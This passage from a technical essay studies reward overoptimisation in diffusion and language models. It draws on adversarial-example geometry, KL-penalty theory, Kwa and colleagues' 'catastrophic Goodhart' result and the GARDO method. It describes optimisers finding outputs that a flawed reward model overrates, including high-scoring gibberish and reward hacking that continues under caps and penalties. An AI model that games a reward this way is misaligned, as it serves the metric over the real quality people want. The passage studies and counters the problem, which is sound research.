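Results in Hwang and Sung's *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* suggest how far such a search goes beyond random sampling. On FLUX, ordinary images had an average Aesthetic Score of 5.99, while the best of 60 averaged 6.53 and the best of 200 averaged 6.65. These figures fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.24. On that curve, random sampling would need about a million draws to match the gradient search's score of 7.12 after 60 steps, and about 10³³ to match its 8.91 after 200. Extrapolating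 a bell curve that far is unreliable, but even a million draws would include about 100 instances of an error that occurs once in 10,000 samples, so the error's rarity would give no protection.

### The freedom that statistical tests leave

Passing statistical tests doesn't replace the missing bound, because the tests leave most of the search space open. The spectral constraints of Hwang and Sung, among the strictest in use, impose two equations on each of FLUX's 2,048 blocks, or 4,096 in all. Each equation normally removes one of the 65,536 dimensions, so about 61,440 remain. The optimiser can choose all 32,768 phases freely, and the other 28,672 dimensions are in the magnitudes.

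The constraints barely restrict a gradient search. If the reward gradient has no special relation to them, they remove on average a sixteenth of its squared length, which leaves it about 97% as long as before. Tests that accept a range of values instead of one exact value remove no dimensions.

Blocks of 8 would double the number of equations to 8,192, but Hwang and Sung point out that smaller blocks move the permitted set further from genuine noise, whose block totals vary naturally. Most of the remaining freedom is necessary, because without it, ordinary noise couldn't produce different images. The danger depends on how many of the permitted vectors lead to errors, which we can't learn by counting dimensions.

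### Errors among ordinary inputs

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows what can happen even when the constraint is perfect. A network is given points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and has to tell which sphere each point is on. All points on a sphere are equally probable, so a search that rescales the point to its sphere's radius after every step never leaves the training distribution.

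A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more, but gradient search along the sphere still found some. The nearest error found was on average only 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

This network would be safe to use with best-of-100. If its error rate is below one in ten million, the best of 100 ordinary points is an error less than once in 100,000 tries. But the network is unsafe to optimise against, even though the search satisfies the distribution constraint exactly.

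Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors have to be close if they exist at all. Suppose a network misclassifies a share ε of the inner sphere. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they all lie together in a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with a small share of the surface must reach almost that far. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

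Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability ε. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million increases it only to 0.23.

More training doesn't necessarily remove the errors either. Gilmer and colleagues started a simpler network from settings that classified every point correctly, then trained it on a million points. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps their search could find errors again. Training minimises the average loss, which errors this rare hardly affect.

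Later work limits what can be concluded about real data from the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to classifiers that make errors. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) finds that a classifier can be quite robust when each class occupies only a small region of the sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that the bound alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

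Gilmer and colleagues had already found that geometry alone doesn't force errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to be as close to the images as they are in practice. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so better training could move them further away.

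These objections matter less for noise optimisation, because its inputs are Gaussian and lie almost exactly on a sphere. The sphere's radius is √D, which cancels the √n in the formula, so the average distance to a failure is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) in any number of dimensions. If one noise vector in 100 gives a bad image for a given prompt, the average distance to a bad vector is at most about 2.3. If only one in a million does, it is at most about 4.8. For comparison, two independent FLUX noise vectors are 362 apart.

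The same bound applies to failures that pass every Gaussianity test. If the tests accept 99% of the failing vectors, leaving out the other 1% hardly changes ε or the distance. So a penalty that keeps noise typical, or even one that keeps it near its starting point, can't exclude all failures unless it also excludes most movement. However, a nearby failure is harmful only if the search finds it. Following the reward gradient shouldn't lead to a bad image that the reward model scores correctly, so the danger comes from bad images that the model overrates.

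### When only the reward decides

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same weakness, although it works with whole distributions. With a penalty weight of β, the optimal distribution has the same form as the noise distribution that Shin and colleagues start from:

p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use this to compare two outputs:

p*(x₁)/p*(x₂) = (p(x₁)/p(x₂)) · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β).

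If the original model was equally likely to produce either image, the first factor is 1 and the ratio depends only on their rewards and β. Suppose x₁ is the worse image but the reward model scores it 2 points higher. With β = 0.5, the fine-tuned model produces it 55 times as often as x₂. Raising β to 2 reduces the ratio to 2.7, but no value of β makes the better image more likely than the worse one.

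In noise optimisation this situation is normal, because noise vectors with the same norm all have the same density.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect of stronger optimisation in language models. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), they found that a little optimisation against a flawed reward model helped, but performance on the true objective started to fall when the KL divergence grew too large. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

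An example from Kwa and colleagues produces such a curve. Let V be an output's true quality, drawn from a standard Gaussian, and let the reward be V + X, where X is the reward model's error. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 have Gaussian errors with mean 0 and variance 4, while the reward model scores all other outputs perfectly. The error therefore averages zero at every level of quality. Keeping only outputs above a reward threshold gives approximately the following:

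| Reward threshold | Share of outputs kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.41 |

Mild selection mostly picks outputs that are actually good, but stricter selection mostly picks mediocre outputs with large positive errors, because errors of 3 or 4 are more common than outputs with a true quality that high. Kwa and colleagues say the average true quality of the selected outputs approaches 0 at very high thresholds, but their numbers imply that it slowly approaches 1. Either way, it stays bounded, while selecting on true quality would raise it without limit.

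### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also ask whether a KL penalty can ensure that optimisation improves true quality. The answer depends on how common extreme rewards are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, the average reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays as close to zero as one likes.

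The proof relies on changing only a few outputs. If outputs with rewards above a very high value t are made to occur with probability c/t, the average reward rises by about c or more. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, one output in 1,000 has a reward above 10,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats if ordinary outputs exceed t with probability 1/t³. If they exceeded t with probability e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

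If errors cause the reward's heavy tail and true quality is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence can hardly change the average quality. The reward can therefore become enormous while the outputs are on average no better. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. In the example, though, 999 outputs in 1,000 are still ordinary, so the main problem is that the optimisation doesn't improve quality.

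A different kind of constraint wouldn't necessarily help. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selecting outputs above a reward threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. The benefit of selection therefore disappears, although the density ratio still limits harm.

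By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a weaker KL penalty gives better outputs. The exponential factor in p* then splits into exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so the error doesn't affect how strongly the optimisation favours quality. If quality has variance 1 and the error has variance 4, both Gaussian, a divergence of 10 nats raises the average quality by 2 and the average error by 8. The average reward therefore rises by 10, five times the actual improvement in quality.

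Kwa and colleagues examined two language reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. The scores looked light-tailed on most tests, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings. Using the best one for 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

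They noted that a stronger search might find more, and Zhang and colleagues have since found high-scoring gibberish for other reward models. But gibberish is too improbable to be evidence of a heavy tail in the sense of the theorem. If 1% of answers were a string that scored 26 points higher than ordinary text but was 10,000 nats less probable, the average score would rise by only 0.26 points, while the KL divergence would rise by about 100 nats.

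So heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that errors and quality are dependent, as in the table above. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would rule out heavy tails, but it wouldn't remove this dependence. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewards capped at 1 still led to reward hacking.

### Good outputs can be rare too

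The density-ratio bound limits good outputs as well as errors, because a constraint that depends only on probability treats rare outputs the same way whether they are good or bad. If a generator produces the desired result once in 10,000 draws, a constraint with C = 100 allows it at most 1% of the time.

He et al. demonstrate this with a counting task. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original generator drew the right number 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 9% with a strong KL penalty, 27% with a weaker one and 28% with none. Their method, GARDO, reached 38%, which is 38 times the original rate and so is possible only if C is at least 38.

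GARDO penalises only the images whose reward looks suspicious. It uses two other reward models, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, as a check. For each image it calculates

U = (share of the batch it beats on the target reward) − (average share it beats on the other two).

A high U means that the target reward scores the image much higher than the other rewards do. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to roughly the 10% of images with the highest U. Bukharin and colleagues found that large disagreements between reward models signal errors, while small ones are mostly noise, which supports this choice.

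GARDO also makes the current generator the new reference when the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps. A further rule gives extra credit to images that score well and differ from others made with the same prompt.

The table shows results after 2,000 training steps with GenEval as the reward. PickScore and HPSv3 are independent checks, but the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward are not, because GARDO uses them to decide which images to penalise.

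| Method | GenEval (target) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety rule | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same target score as unpenalised training with far less damage. However, both independent scores ended slightly below the original generator's, while the ordinary KL penalty raised them. The ordinary penalty also gave a lower target score, so the table doesn't show which method would be better at the same target score.

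In a second test, He and colleagues used a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and raised HPSv3 from 9.70 to 12.17. An ordinary KL penalty reached 0.90 on GenEval and 10.04 on HPSv3 after 1,200 steps. This is better evidence for GARDO, because it scored higher on both with a third of the training. Its images still became less varied, and their score on the same diversity measure fell from 21.84 to 14.57.

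Results from longer training suggest that GARDO slows reward hacking more than it stops it. When the reward was the accuracy of text drawn in the image, extending training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.96. But two scores that were not rewarded fell, HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval from 0.65 to 0.60.

Moving the reference makes such drift possible because the constraint then limits only the distance since the last reset, not the total distance from the original generator. If a Gaussian moves the same distance in the same direction between resets, its KL divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the number of resets, so twenty resets would allow 400 times the divergence of one.

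GARDO also depends on the reward models it compares. If all three overrate the same bad image, U stays low and GARDO does not penalise it. GARDO does penalise an unusual but excellent image if only the target reward scores it highly, because U is then high.
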